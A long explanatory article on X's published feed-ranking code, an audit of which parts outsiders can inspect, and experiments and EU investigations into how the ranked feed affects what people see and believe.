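Since August, X has come much closer to keeping Musk's promise to publish new code every four weeks. Mick records changes in late September, in mid-October, three times in November and in early December. The December update changed 211 files and added 15,000 lines.

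### An audit that starts from the feed

Researchers rarely audit recommender systems by reading their code. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 studies of algorithms, only one of which inspected source code, and that was for news apps. Researchers usually create test accounts or collect posts and infer the rules from what appears. Those methods can detect a skew in the feed but can't identify which part of the software causes it.

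Reading all 615,000 lines isn't practical either, so Bekavac and Mayer used X's public statements to list the parts worth inspecting, such as Grok and paid verification. They then started from the code that assembles the finished feed and traced each part back to the source of its information. For example, if the feed removes posts labelled as spam, they would look for the program that stores the label, and then the one that decides which posts get it. Each trail ended either inside the repository or at a "dead-end", where running code depends on something X hasn't published.

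They also checked that the For You feed uses each piece of code. Large repositories accumulate abandoned code, and a rule that no program uses doesn't affect what people see.

Finally, they graded each component by how much of it an outsider can inspect:

- **Fully inspectable (Class I).** The repository contains both the logic and its numbers.
- **Parameter-dependent (Class II).** The logic is public, but X sets the numbers elsewhere.
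- **Interface only (Class III).** The code sends a request to a service or model that X hasn't published, so outsiders can see only what it asks for and what comes back.
- **Opaque (Class IV).** The repository contains little more than a name.

The formula for an account's reputation score is in Class I. It starts from PageRank, a measure of importance that is high for accounts followed by other important accounts:

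Reputation = 130 + 5.21 × ln(PageRank)

The software rounds the score and keeps it between 0 and 100. Before a penalty for accounts that follow many more people than follow them, a PageRank of 0.0001 gives a score of 82 and one of 0.00001 gives 70, so a tenfold difference in PageRank changes the score by about 12 points. Anyone can check this arithmetic, but nobody outside X can calculate a real account's score because X didn't publish the data and settings that produce the PageRank values.

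### One reply's path through the 2025 code

Bekavac and Mayer show how the grades work by following a reply from a paying user with a blue checkmark as the software evaluates it for a viewer who doesn't follow that user.

| Stage | What happens to the reply | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching | A program combines about 35 sources of posts from strangers | II for which sources run; III for several of the sources |
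| First filters | The software drops the reply if it is over 48 hours old, a duplicate or already seen | I |
| Adding information | Other services supply the author's checkmark, a similarity score and, if switched on, Grok's labels | III |
| Ranking | A model called Navi predicts 15 reactions, and the software adds them up and applies two discounts | III for the model; II for the weights and discounts |
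| Later filters | If switched on, four filters act on Grok's labels | II for the filters; III for the labels |
| Assembly | The software combines the ranked posts with about 20 other modules, such as ads | I for their positions; IV for a video carousel |

By default, the code multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if it comes from a stranger and by 0.75 if it is a reply. A stranger's reply therefore keeps 0.5625 of its original score, so a score of 0.08 would fall to 0.045.

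The published code set all 30 weights to 0.0 by default. Those values would give every post a score of zero, so X must have kept the real ones somewhere else. The code also listed permitted ranges, but 22 of the weights could be any number from −10,000 to 10,000, so an outsider couldn't tell whether X rewarded or penalized posts for those reactions.

Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 dead-ends. The parts that decide which posts appear, and in what order, were mostly in the two least inspectable classes. Grok made inspection harder. A researcher with access to the 2023 moderation models could have studied how they separated acceptable posts from abusive ones, but the code shows only which labels Grok assigns, not how it chooses them.

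Old files from 2023 refer to 36 settings that the 2025 release doesn't define anywhere. Bekavac and Mayer found all 36 in the July 2023 version, and the 2025 feed no longer runs the code that uses them, so their absence doesn't show that X is hiding them. One of the settings belongs to a filter against posts from "competitor" accounts. Someone who found it by searching the repository could easily have reported that X suppresses its rivals. Bekavac and Mayer admit that they would have made mistakes of this kind if they hadn't checked for abandoned code.

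By 2025, the running code no longer included explicit score boosts for Twitter Blue subscribers. But the checkmark was still an input to Navi, which could have learned to favor it, penalize it or ignore it.

All of this describes the September 2025 repository. The audit came out in November 2026, but Bekavac and Mayer didn't analyse the new repository, because they had started before X released it and X's transparency pages still pointed to the old one. The same method would work on the current system, but it might produce different findings.

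### Which gaps the August release closed

The table compares their 13 dead ends with what is known about the newer code. "Unclear" means that Antipov's and onyxdigital's accounts of the August release, and Mick's account of the December one, don't include enough information to tell.

| Missing in September 2025 | Position since August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Values of the ranking weights | Closed: X published them for the new ranker |
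| The Phoenix model and its list of reactions | Partly closed: the code and the list are public, but the production model's trained numbers aren't |
| The Navi model | Overtaken: Phoenix ranks posts in the new design |
| Services behind SimClusters similarity scores | Partly closed: X published SimClusters code, but its live settings are unclear |
| The program that produces Grok's labels | Partly closed: Grox is public, but the prompts aren't |
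| Definitions of Grok's labels, including the political one | Open, since the prompts would contain the criteria |
| Switches that turn components on and off | Partly closed: many are public, but at least one in the ranker isn't |
| Data behind the reputation score | Unclear |
| The numbers that identify Grok's topic categories | Unclear |
| The list of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into feeds | Unclear |
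| The index of "evergreen" videos | Unclear |
| The source of the gold, gray and older checkmarks | Unclear |
| The software behind the video carousel | Unclear |

The weights were probably the most valuable item on this list. In May, helloai warned readers that any ordering of "what matters most" was informed guesswork. Since August, people have been able to debate the actual numbers, and X's engineers corrected the most popular misreading of them within a day.

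Antipov found that several labels used by the filters hide a post from people who don't follow the author while leaving it visible to followers. This could explain why an author's regular readers keep responding to a post that has stopped reaching anyone new. Another label, named for emergency use only, puts a post behind a warning and keeps it out of the main feed. The name doesn't establish what X would count as an emergency.

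Some of the new code contains policy decisions that X hadn't announced. According to onyxdigital, the check for coordinated reply spam ignores threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers. It also skips replies from accounts with high reputation scores or gray badges, which X gives to governments and international organisations. These exemptions may be justified, but users can object to them only because X published the code.

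The same blogger noticed that the spam check refers to a model from Google's Gemma family. The name may be a leftover, so it doesn't prove that X uses Gemma, and onyxdigital couldn't tell which model runs in production. But it is a reason not to assume that every language model processing posts on X is Grok.

### Why X publishes some details and withholds others

X says it wants people to judge for themselves "whether a platform is limiting their reach, whether the system is fair", according to the announcement quoted in Social Media Today. Pensler reports that Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch that the company wanted outsiders to audit and criticise the code, and that X would listen. No other major social network publishes this much.

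X has stronger reasons for withholding some of the rest than others. The trained model and users' histories contain commercially valuable information, and the histories are also private. Withholding the prompts is harder to justify. X did so to keep spammers from gaming its checks, but it published the 1,000-follower threshold, which spammers can easily exploit by replying to smaller accounts.

In his 2023 commentary for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan argued that the risk of gaming isn't in principle a reason for secrecy, because platforms can detect manipulation and design algorithms that resist it. He added that doing so is harder for a company that has let go of so many engineers. Bekavac and Mayer accept that trade secrets and security justify some omissions, but outsiders can't tell which omissions are justified without seeing what X left out. X could avoid most of the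 risk by showing the prompts to a few auditors under a confidentiality agreement.

### Why the live feed may differ

Even a complete release wouldn't prove that X runs the code it publishes. The published and running versions could differ without any dishonesty, because X tests changes on some users before others and can change many settings without updating the public code.

The 2025 repository includes an optional feature that multiplies the ranking weights by random factors that depend on the user and the day. If the factor for likes were 1.2, a weight of 0.5 would become 0.6 for that user until the next day. Another option replaces the weights with values from outside. Both are off by default in the public code.

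The published code does not include the trained model, which limits what outsiders can verify. For example, Leibniz-HBI notes that critics have accused Musk of increasing his own reach. Even if no line of the code mentions him, Phoenix looks up learned numbers for every author, and those numbers could favor his posts. The code would be the same whether they did so because many people engage with his posts or because someone at X had changed the numbers.

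Social Media Today reports that Coleman suggested users give a language model the source code and their account data and ask what affects their posts. That could work well for fixed rules, such as whether a post is too old to appear. But it can't reveal the score Phoenix gave a post for a particular viewer, because the files don't include the numbers needed to calculate it.

Users can test a few rules by looking at their feeds. Mick found that For You includes only original posts, not replies, from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. If a stranger's reply appeared, the rule would be wrong, switched off or subject to an exception. But a month without one would be only weak evidence that the rest of the code is accurate, and no evidence about the weights.

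A convincing test would need X's cooperation. X could choose a random sample of feeds it had already served and give auditors the candidate posts, the viewers' histories, the settings and the trained model from the same moment. The auditors would also need the labels Grok had stored at the time, not new ones. They would then run the published code on this data and compare the resulting order of posts with what the viewers saw.

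### Musk's promise of outside verification

In July 2026 Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase and let outsiders verify it. The August release was a large step, but it covered only the code that ranks and filters For You posts. Social Media Today found the promise a little disingenuous because Musk had claimed to have opened the algorithm three years earlier.

Pensler, citing TechCrunch, writes that researchers looked at the code before its release, but doesn't name them or describe any findings. Nothing in the report indicates that they had access to the live system, so they may not have been able to check the code against it. By early December, no named outside group appears to have confirmed that the published code produces the feeds people see. X has therefore kept part of its promise to publish, but there is no good evidence yet that it has kept its promise of verification.

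### Under the Hood

X released one tool, called Under the Hood, that gives users information from the live system. *X is testing a tool...* (Bell, 2026) reported its launch on the day of the August release. The tool lists "labels" that can reduce the visibility of a user's posts or account. X avoids the word "shadowbanning", which usually means limiting someone's reach without telling them.

At first, X offered its official shadowban checker only to a random group of accounts that were at least a year old and had at least ten posts in the previous month. Roboin Blog's *I tried X's official shadowban checker, "Under the hood"* (2026) describes one account's report. It covered 383 posts from July and showed a spam label on two of them (0.52%). The label hid those posts from recommendations to people who didn't follow the author. The account itself had no labels.

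The label's name includes "high recall", which in machine learning usually describes a classifier set to catch as much spam as possible, even if that means flagging more legitimate posts. The report doesn't identify the two posts, so the author can't use it to check whether they were spam. Roboin Blog suggests that X may have left out the posts' identities to prevent abuse.

The report is also late. X generated it on 8 August, and the blogger, who didn't have access at launch, could open the tool by the end of that month. By then the posts were one to two months old. The feed normally drops posts after two days, so even a successful complaint would have come too late to help them. Many users will find the file hard to read because it is in JSON, a format meant for software.

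*X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility* (Washenko, 2026) reported on 21 September that the tool had begun to cover restrictions required by local law. X says it has published the code that generates the reports, so outsiders can check which labels the tool is supposed to include. However, some demoted replies never get a label, and the reports contain no ranking scores. If an author's posts reach few people and the report is empty, the author cannot tell whether the cause is an unlabelled demotion, a low prediction from Phoenix or a lack of interest.

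## What experiments and audits have measured

X's published code shows how the software scores a post. Researchers have to study real feeds and users to find out what people see as a result and how it affects them. Several teams have done this well, but journals often publish their results years after they collected the data.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) appeared in Nature's issue of 9 April 2026, about a week after the probable launch of Grok's "full power", but participants in its experiment used X in the summer of 2023, before Grok existed. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) appeared in PNAS in August 2026, but its main data come from September and October 2024, about a year and a half before that launch.

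Both studies describe rankers older than Grok's, though readers could mistake them for studies of Grok's feed because of their publication dates. The findings are relevant to Phoenix because the older rankers also predicted engagement, but they can't show whether the change to Grok made anything better or worse.

### What the older feeds promoted

Before Musk bought Twitter, the company ran an experiment on about two million users and found that ranking favored right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones. Outside researchers couldn't assign users to feeds this way, so some created test accounts. For *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), Duskin, Schafer and colleagues ran 20 automated accounts between September and November 2022 and got usable data from 18. Each account followed one US Senate candidate, then kept adding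 accounts to follow. Whom an account followed had the largest effect on the political slant of what it saw, and the ranked feed added a small shift to the right for every group.

These accounts never liked, reposted or wrote anything. They could show which posts the software selected for an account with a given network, but not how those posts affected people's opinions or emotions. The same method would reveal even less about Phoenix, because its inputs are mostly the viewer's past reactions.

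Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 US Twitter users between 11 and 27 February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that the ranked feed would have shown each person. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, to form a chronological feed. Participants then rated all the tweets, roughly 20 each, in random order. Because each person rated tweets from both feeds, differences between people couldn't explain the results.

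The team found that tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the ratings usually spread. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average tweet in the ranked feed would be angrier than about 68% of the tweets in the chronological one. Among political tweets alone, the difference was 0.75 SD.

Tweets in the ranked feed were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD each. After reading them, people felt worse about the other side (by 0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08 SD). They also felt happier, by 0.12 SD, but angrier, sadder and more anxious too. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to make readers happier and less angry, since platforms want people to come back.

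*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) used the same February 2023 data to study which accounts gained from ranking. It compared the feeds of 188 left-leaning and 188 right-leaning participants. Musk's tweets appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these 376 people and in the ranked feeds of 179. The New York Times, the Associated Press and CNN were among the ten accounts that reached the most people in the chronological feeds, but no traditional news outlet was in the top ten for the ranked feeds.

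Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility than left-leaning ones, regardless of the viewer's politics. This advantage disappeared once researchers accounted for how agitating an account's posts were, whether Musk had replied to it or reposted it, and whether it was verified. These factors can therefore explain the greater visibility without a rule that favors conservatives.

Efstratiou and colleagues also found that subscribing to Twitter Blue didn't make an account more visible than an unverified one. Yet the code that Twitter released a month later multiplied subscribers' scores by 2 or 4. The multiplier may not have been in use in February, or it may have made little difference in competition with other posts.

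Not all the evidence from this period shows ranking favoring the right. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud and colleagues, 2023) used feeds collected from volunteers and found that ranking increased 51 far-left participants' exposure to tweets from far-left accounts they followed. The estimated increase was 22%, but with so few participants the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 43%.

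### What people said they wanted

People might still want a feed full of angry posts, so Milli and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one they were shown. Overall, participants slightly preferred the tweets in the ranked feed to those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, however, they preferred the chronological feed's selection, by 0.18 standard deviations.

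The researchers then simulated a feed based on these answers. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly 20 available, breaking ties at random. The tweets in this feed were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in the feed ranked by engagement.

The feed ranked by readers' stated wishes was also more one-sided. Nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side, while attacks on the opponents remained about as common as before. Breaking ties in favor of less hostile tweets sharply reduced hostility without making the feed more one-sided. Ranking by stated wishes may therefore need a second goal, such as reducing hostility.

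Nobody used the simulated feed, and half of the tweets available to it came from the engagement ranking. X could choose from a much larger pool, which might include polite posts from political opponents. The participants were also more Democratic and younger than Twitter's users as a whole, with about 53% under 35, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a 2020 national survey.

Epstein and colleagues estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach users' For You feeds. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 active US users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, and surveyed them about 19 basic values such as caring, tradition and security. A browser extension collected the users' For You and Following feeds, and a language model trained on people's ratings labeled the values each post expressed.

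To compare these results with each person's own values, they used the Spearman correlation. It is 1 when two lists are in the same order and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For n items without ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between an item's two ranks. The table gives a made-up example with five values.

| Value | Rank in the user's own values | Rank by how much the feed promotes it | d² |
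|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Protecting nature | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Independence | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Security | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Tradition | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 24, so the correlation is 1 − 144/120, or −0.2. This is a mild mismatch, much smaller than if the feed promoted the opposite of everything the user believes. The user's favorite value is still in the middle of the feed's list.

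The average correlation in the study was −0.15, with −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. By contrast, the posts available from followed accounts matched people's values fairly well, with a correlation of 0.30 and no difference between the parties. People had therefore chosen accounts that suited them, but the ranking favored the posts that suited them less. It promoted posts about obeying rules, security and tradition, and demoted posts about caring for others and protecting nature.

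The difference between the parties is the best-supported part of this result. In a replication, Epstein and colleagues again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.20) and this time a very slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04).

### Does the feed learn from anger?

404 Media introduced the study by claiming that X's algorithm learns what people hate and shows them more of it. The researchers proposed such a loop, in which a Democrat argues with a post that offends her values, the model learns that she replies to such posts, and she gets more of them.

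Their evidence for the loop is that people mostly liked and reposted content that matched their values, but replied less selectively. For Democrats, the correlation with their own values was 0.25 for likes, 0.41 for reposts and −0.07 for replies. For Republicans, it was 0.22, 0.28 and 0.06. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a university news article about the study, overstated the findings when it reported that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, since most engagement went to content they agreed with.

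The figures for replies are also uncertain. Replies made up 6.8% of the recorded engagement, so the researchers' usable data on 961 reactions from 149 people would include only about 65 replies. The researchers cited the 2023 code as evidence that a predicted reply could count 27 times as much as a predicted like, but outsiders didn't know the weight X was using in late 2024.

The researchers also found that posts popular across the platform tended to express values closer to those of Republicans, which suggests a simpler explanation for the gap between the parties. A model that learns from everyone's reactions could promote such posts to Democrats even if no Democrat sent an angry reply.

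Epstein told 404 Media that the study was observational, and he and his colleagues wrote that future research must test whether the loop causes the mismatch. The study also measured only posts from accounts people follow, although provocative posts often come from strangers. To test the loop, researchers could ask a random group of users to stop replying to posts that anger them for a few weeks, then compare their feeds with those of users who didn't change their behavior.

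### Switching the ranked feed on and off

Gauthier and colleagues tested whether X's feed changes people's political views. From July to September 2023, they paid active US users to use a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or chronological, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three-quarters had previously used the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of turning the ranking on and turning it off.

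The table shows the main results. The first three columns of figures cover people who started on the chronological feed. The last compares people who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological feed with those who stayed on the ranked feed. Small discrepancies are due to rounding.

| Outcome | Stayed on chronological | Switched to ranked | Effect of turning ranking on | Effect of turning ranking off |
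|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |
| Share of policy priorities that matched Republicans' | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not view Ukraine's president positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 | +0.2 |
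| Followed a political activist | 12.0% | 14.4% | +2.3 | −0.7 |

Turning the ranking on moved people to the right on all three political questions. These effects were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce differences so large. Turning it off had no significant effect on any of the three. When the researchers combined all the questions about policy and current events, turning the ranking on had an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group past about 5% of the other participants. That is a small change for one person, but it could matter across millions of users.

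The ranking had no detectable effect on which party people supported or how warmly they felt toward the two parties. The changes in opinion seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly shifted, but the sample was too small to be sure.

Turning on the ranked feed changed people's opinions, but turning it off did not change them back. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because people had followed new accounts in the meantime and would still be following them after the ranking was turned off. They collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed and found that people who switched to the ranked feed had become more likely to follow conservative activists. Their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched.

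This could also explain why researchers who turned off the ranked feeds of Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US election found no effect on political attitudes. Most of those users had already spent years with ranked feeds.

The result could instead reflect differences between the people who started on each feed. The experiment randomly assigned the feed they used during the study, but they had chosen their original feed themselves. Those who started on the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. The researchers adjusted for such differences and got similar results, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a wish for control, which might make people react more strongly to a feed that someone else picks.

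Some participants also let the team record the first 100 posts in their chronological and ranked feeds. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one, while liberal posts made up 32.0% and 33.0%. Liberal posts were about twice as common as conservative ones in both feeds, in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. The largest change was in posts by news organisations, which fell from 26.7% of the chronological feed to 11.3% of the ranked one. Posts by political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

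### When a language model reorders the feed

Unlike these experiments, the one in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to rank posts by their content. The researchers did not use Grok or ask X for permission. They recruited participants between 7 July and 14 August 2024, during the US presidential campaign, and 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed the study.

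Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their For You feed and sent it to the researchers' server. There a language model read each political post and counted how many of eight hostile or undemocratic attitudes it expressed. The software moved posts that expressed at least four. For example, a post that insulted the other party, called its voters untrustworthy and rejected all compromise would express three and stay where it was. If it also approved of violence against them, the software would move it. The reordered feed appeared after a delay of about three seconds.

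Each participant used an unchanged feed for three days. For the next seven days, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed in one experiment and inserted extra hostile posts at random positions in another. Both experiments had a control group whose feed order didn't change. The extra posts came from other participants' feeds because the researchers had no access to X's full collection of posts.

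Before and after the study, participants rated their feelings toward the opposing party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Moving hostile posts down raised ratings by 2.1 degrees relative to the control group (95% confidence interval: 0.2 to 4.1), and adding hostile posts lowered them by 2.5 degrees (0.2 to 4.8). The researchers compared each effect to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between US parties. Both intervals come close to zero, so the effects could be much smaller.

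The feed also changed people's moods while they used it. In short surveys placed among the posts, anger fell by about 5 points on a 100-point scale when the extension moved hostile posts down and rose by about 5 when it added them. The researchers found no effect on emotions in the survey after the experiment. About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect of the extension, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

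The two treatments had effects of similar size, although the first cut people's exposure to hostile posts by 91% and the second raised it by only 23%. A small increase in hostile posts might do as much harm as removing nearly all of them does good, but the intervals are so wide that the similarity could also be due to chance.

Reports differ on whether showing people fewer hostile posts reduces their use of X. In the 2024 version of their paper, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. *Science* published a revised version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. According to ScienceBlog's report on that version, people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, though they engaged slightly more often with those they did see. The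 Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also reported less time and fewer likes. The later version should take precedence, and its results give a company that wants people to stay longer a reason not to copy the method.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested a language model that reordered people's X feeds according to values they had chosen. The new order had no correlation with X's own, and the researchers concluded that current ranking doesn't reflect the values users want to see. The result suggests that predicted engagement is a poor substitute for those values. It doesn't show that people would be happier with the new order, because a hockey fan's values may have little to do with how much hockey the fan wants to see.

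X could use Grok's labels much as these experiments used theirs, since Grok also reads posts before the software ranks them. But the effect of such a model depends on the goal its owner gives it. Piccardi and colleagues published the eight attitudes their model looked for and measured the results, so critics can argue about whether a platform should demote those kinds of political speech. X hasn't published the prompts that would show its criteria. Its rule against showing insulting posts to non-followers might reduce hostility, or it might mostly catch jokes and blunt criticism.

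The experiment was also limited to one week, to desktop computers, and to partisans whose feeds were at least 5% political. It might have had no effect on people who mainly use X to follow sports.

### What each method can show

The methods in these studies answer different questions.

| Method | Example and dates of data | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment to a feed | Gauthier and colleagues, July–September 2023 | How one feed affects people compared with another | Which part of the feed caused the effect |
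| Random reordering of posts | Piccardi and colleagues, summer 2024 | How one kind of post affects people | Why X's ranker showed them such posts in the first place |
| Comparing two feeds for the same person | Milli and colleagues, February 2023; Epstein and colleagues, September–October 2024 | What ranking promotes or demotes | Lasting effects on people |
| Test accounts | Duskin and colleagues, September–November 2022 | What an account with a given network sees | How people respond |
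| Simulation | Li and Gao, posts about the 2024 US election | What changing one part would do in a model of the system | Whether the live system would respond in the same way |

Differences in study design help explain why some results seem to conflict. Milli and colleagues found that ranked tweets made people feel worse about their political opponents, and Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile posts had the same effect. Gauthier and colleagues, however, found that seven weeks of the ranked feed had no effect on these feelings. Milli's team asked about feelings straight after each tweet, and Piccardi's team changed the number of hostile posts while leaving most of the feed alone. In Gauthier's study, switching to the ranked feed also added entertainment and removed news, which could have diluted or cancelled out any effect of the hostile posts.

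No study of users could identify which part of X's software caused a change in what they saw. If people see more posts from activists after turning the ranking on, the cause could be the search for posts from accounts they don't follow, the predictions of how they will respond to each post, the weights on those predictions, or a fixed rule. Outsiders can change which feed a person uses or reorder the posts that arrive, but they can't change an individual weight inside X.

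Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 ranker and simulated how it would spread posts from the 2024 election. Changing the ranker's weights did little to reduce the advantage of posts that linked to unreliable sources, and sometimes increased it. In the simulation, they had more success with a rule that lowered a post's score unless the model predicted enough replies and quotes, which they treat as signs of thought. The rule did not reduce overall engagement.

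That rule depends on replies being thoughtful. If Epstein and colleagues are right that people often reply to posts that offend their values, requiring replies could favor provocative posts. The simulation can't show whether this would happen with real people because its users behave as the researchers programmed them to.

### What should carry over to Phoenix

The findings of Piccardi and colleagues depend least on the ranker. Their study measured how people respond to hostile posts, and readers have no reason to respond differently to a post that Phoenix picked. Hostile posts made up about 11% of the feed at the start of the 2024 experiment, but that share may have changed since then.

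X's ranked feed will probably also keep promoting posts that get strong reactions, since X still ranks posts by adding up predicted reactions. In the 2023 data collected by Gauthier and colleagues, the average post in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes as the average post in the chronological feed. Phoenix probably predicts reactions more accurately than the 2023 system did, so its feed is unlikely to show as few of these posts as a chronological one.

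The emotional content of the feed is harder to predict. Since 2023, X has lowered the weight of replies relative to likes, added a bonus for mutuals' posts and built labels for bait. Each change could reduce the anger that Milli and colleagues measured. Bier also claims, without supporting evidence, that X cut ragebait tenfold with a change it made almost two years after Epstein and colleagues collected their data.

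The shift toward conservative content may be different under Phoenix. The analysis by Efstratiou and colleagues suggests that the shift came from agitating posts and Musk's attention. If so, its size would depend on who provokes reactions today and whom Musk replies to. Phoenix also learns from the people who now use X, and that audience may have changed, so the shift could have grown, shrunk or reversed without any political rule in the code.

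Phoenix could also change how long early exposure affects a feed. It uses a viewer's past reactions to choose posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, so someone who liked an activist's posts in May might keep seeing similar ones in June without following anyone. That would make the effect of early exposure last longer. But Phoenix responds quickly to new behavior, so a few weeks of liking other posts might undo that effect.

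### How to test the Grok change

Comparing feeds from 2024 with feeds from late 2026 would not be enough. Wars, elections and changes in who uses X would alter what people post, whatever ranker the company used. Researchers could deal with part of this problem by comparing the ranked feed with a chronological feed in both periods:

Change due to ranking = (ranked − chronological, after) − (ranked − chronological, before)

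In 2023, conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, a gap of 2.5 percentage points. If a new study found 24% in the ranked feed and 20% in the chronological one, the conservative share of the ranked feed would have risen by 6.9 points, but only 1.5 points of that would be due to the ranking (4.0 minus 2.5). The other 5.4 points would reflect what followed accounts were posting.

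The calculation assumes that the ranking doesn't affect the chronological feed, which is only partly true. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues showed that a ranked feed changes whom people follow, so part of its influence carries over into the chronological feed, and the subtraction removes that part. Researchers would also have to check that their comparison feed was chronological, because X began ranking the Following feed in 2025.

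Testing whether the feed's effect on opinions has changed would be harder still. The 95% confidence interval for the overall political effect in 2023 ran from 0.04 to 0.21 SD, and no new study can narrow that interval. Even if researchers measured today's effect perfectly, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a change only if it were about 0.12 SD, enough to roughly eliminate or double the effect.

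The feed counts that Jonathan Stray and a few other users made in 2026 include no information about anger, satisfaction or political views.

X could run a much better test because it can still change the ranker and Grok's labels separately. It could randomly assign users to four groups, pairing either the old ranker or Phoenix with Grok's labels on or off. Comparing the groups would separate the effect of the new ranker from the effect of a language model reading posts. X would need to ask users what they wanted to see, as Milli and colleagues did, because time spent and likes would only show which version produced more engagement.

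Even this test would not show whether people post differently once reply bait stops working. If only a quarter of users had a feed that demoted bait, people would still have good reason to write it for the other three-quarters. To measure this effect, X would have to change the feed for whole countries, or for large groups of users who mostly follow one another, and compare them with similar countries or groups whose feeds it did not change.

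## What regulators and prosecutors are examining

X may already have tested the effects of the switch to Grok without publishing the results. Outside researchers can't force it to share them, but regulators and prosecutors can legally demand internal records. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, and investigating judges in Paris are both examining X's ranking. As of early December 2026, neither appears to have issued a finding about it, so their public statements on ranking are still suspicions and allegations.

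### What EU law requires of a feed

The Commission enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA), whose strictest rules apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X. Bekavac and Mayer summarise the DSA articles that matter most for recommender systems.

| Article | What X has to do |
|---|---|
| 27 | Explain in plain language the main parameters its recommender system uses |
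| 34 | Assess the systemic risks its service creates, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, public health and minors |
| 35 | Take steps to reduce those risks |
| 38 | Offer at least one version of the feed that isn't based on profiling, which means using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour |
| 40 | Explain the system's design and logic to regulators who ask, and give vetted researchers the non-public data they need to study systemic risks |

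The DSA doesn't mention source code, and X published its code voluntarily. But the Commission can use Article 40 to ask about the parts X left out.

X could meet much of what Article 27 requires by publishing a short page that lists the reactions its ranker predicts and the weight of each. Repeating the claim in March press reports that engagement no longer counts would mislead users about the main parameters.

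X's Following feed is harder to reconcile with Article 38, which requires a feed option that isn't based on profiling. X began ranking that feed by predicted engagement in 2025, and a feed sorted that way relies on profiling even if the user chose every account in it. To comply, X would need to keep another option, such as showing the newest posts first.

Articles 34 and 35 require X to find out what harm its ranking could cause and act to reduce it, but they don't ban ranking by predicted engagement. If internal tests showed that a new ranker doubled the views of posts with false polling dates, for example, X could lower those posts' scores and check whether their views fell. X could breach the law by launching the ranker without looking for such problems, even if the ranker did no harm.

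### The Commission names the switch to Grok

The Commission opened its first formal proceedings against X on 18 December 2023. They covered X's handling of illegal content and the risks of its recommender systems, along with three other matters that later led to a fine.

In January 2025 the Commission asked X for internal documents on its recommender systems and any recent changes to them, according to EU Reporter's *Digital economy*. It also asked for access to some of X's commercial APIs, which let other companies' software retrieve data from the platform. *Digital economy* and eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments on the DSA* both give 15 February as the deadline for the documents. The Commission hasn't published what it received.

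On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened a new investigation into the Grok functions that X offers users, such as generating text and images. The same day, it widened the 2023 investigation to establish whether X had properly assessed and reduced all the systemic risks of its recommender systems, including the effects of its "recently announced switch to a Grok-based recommender system".

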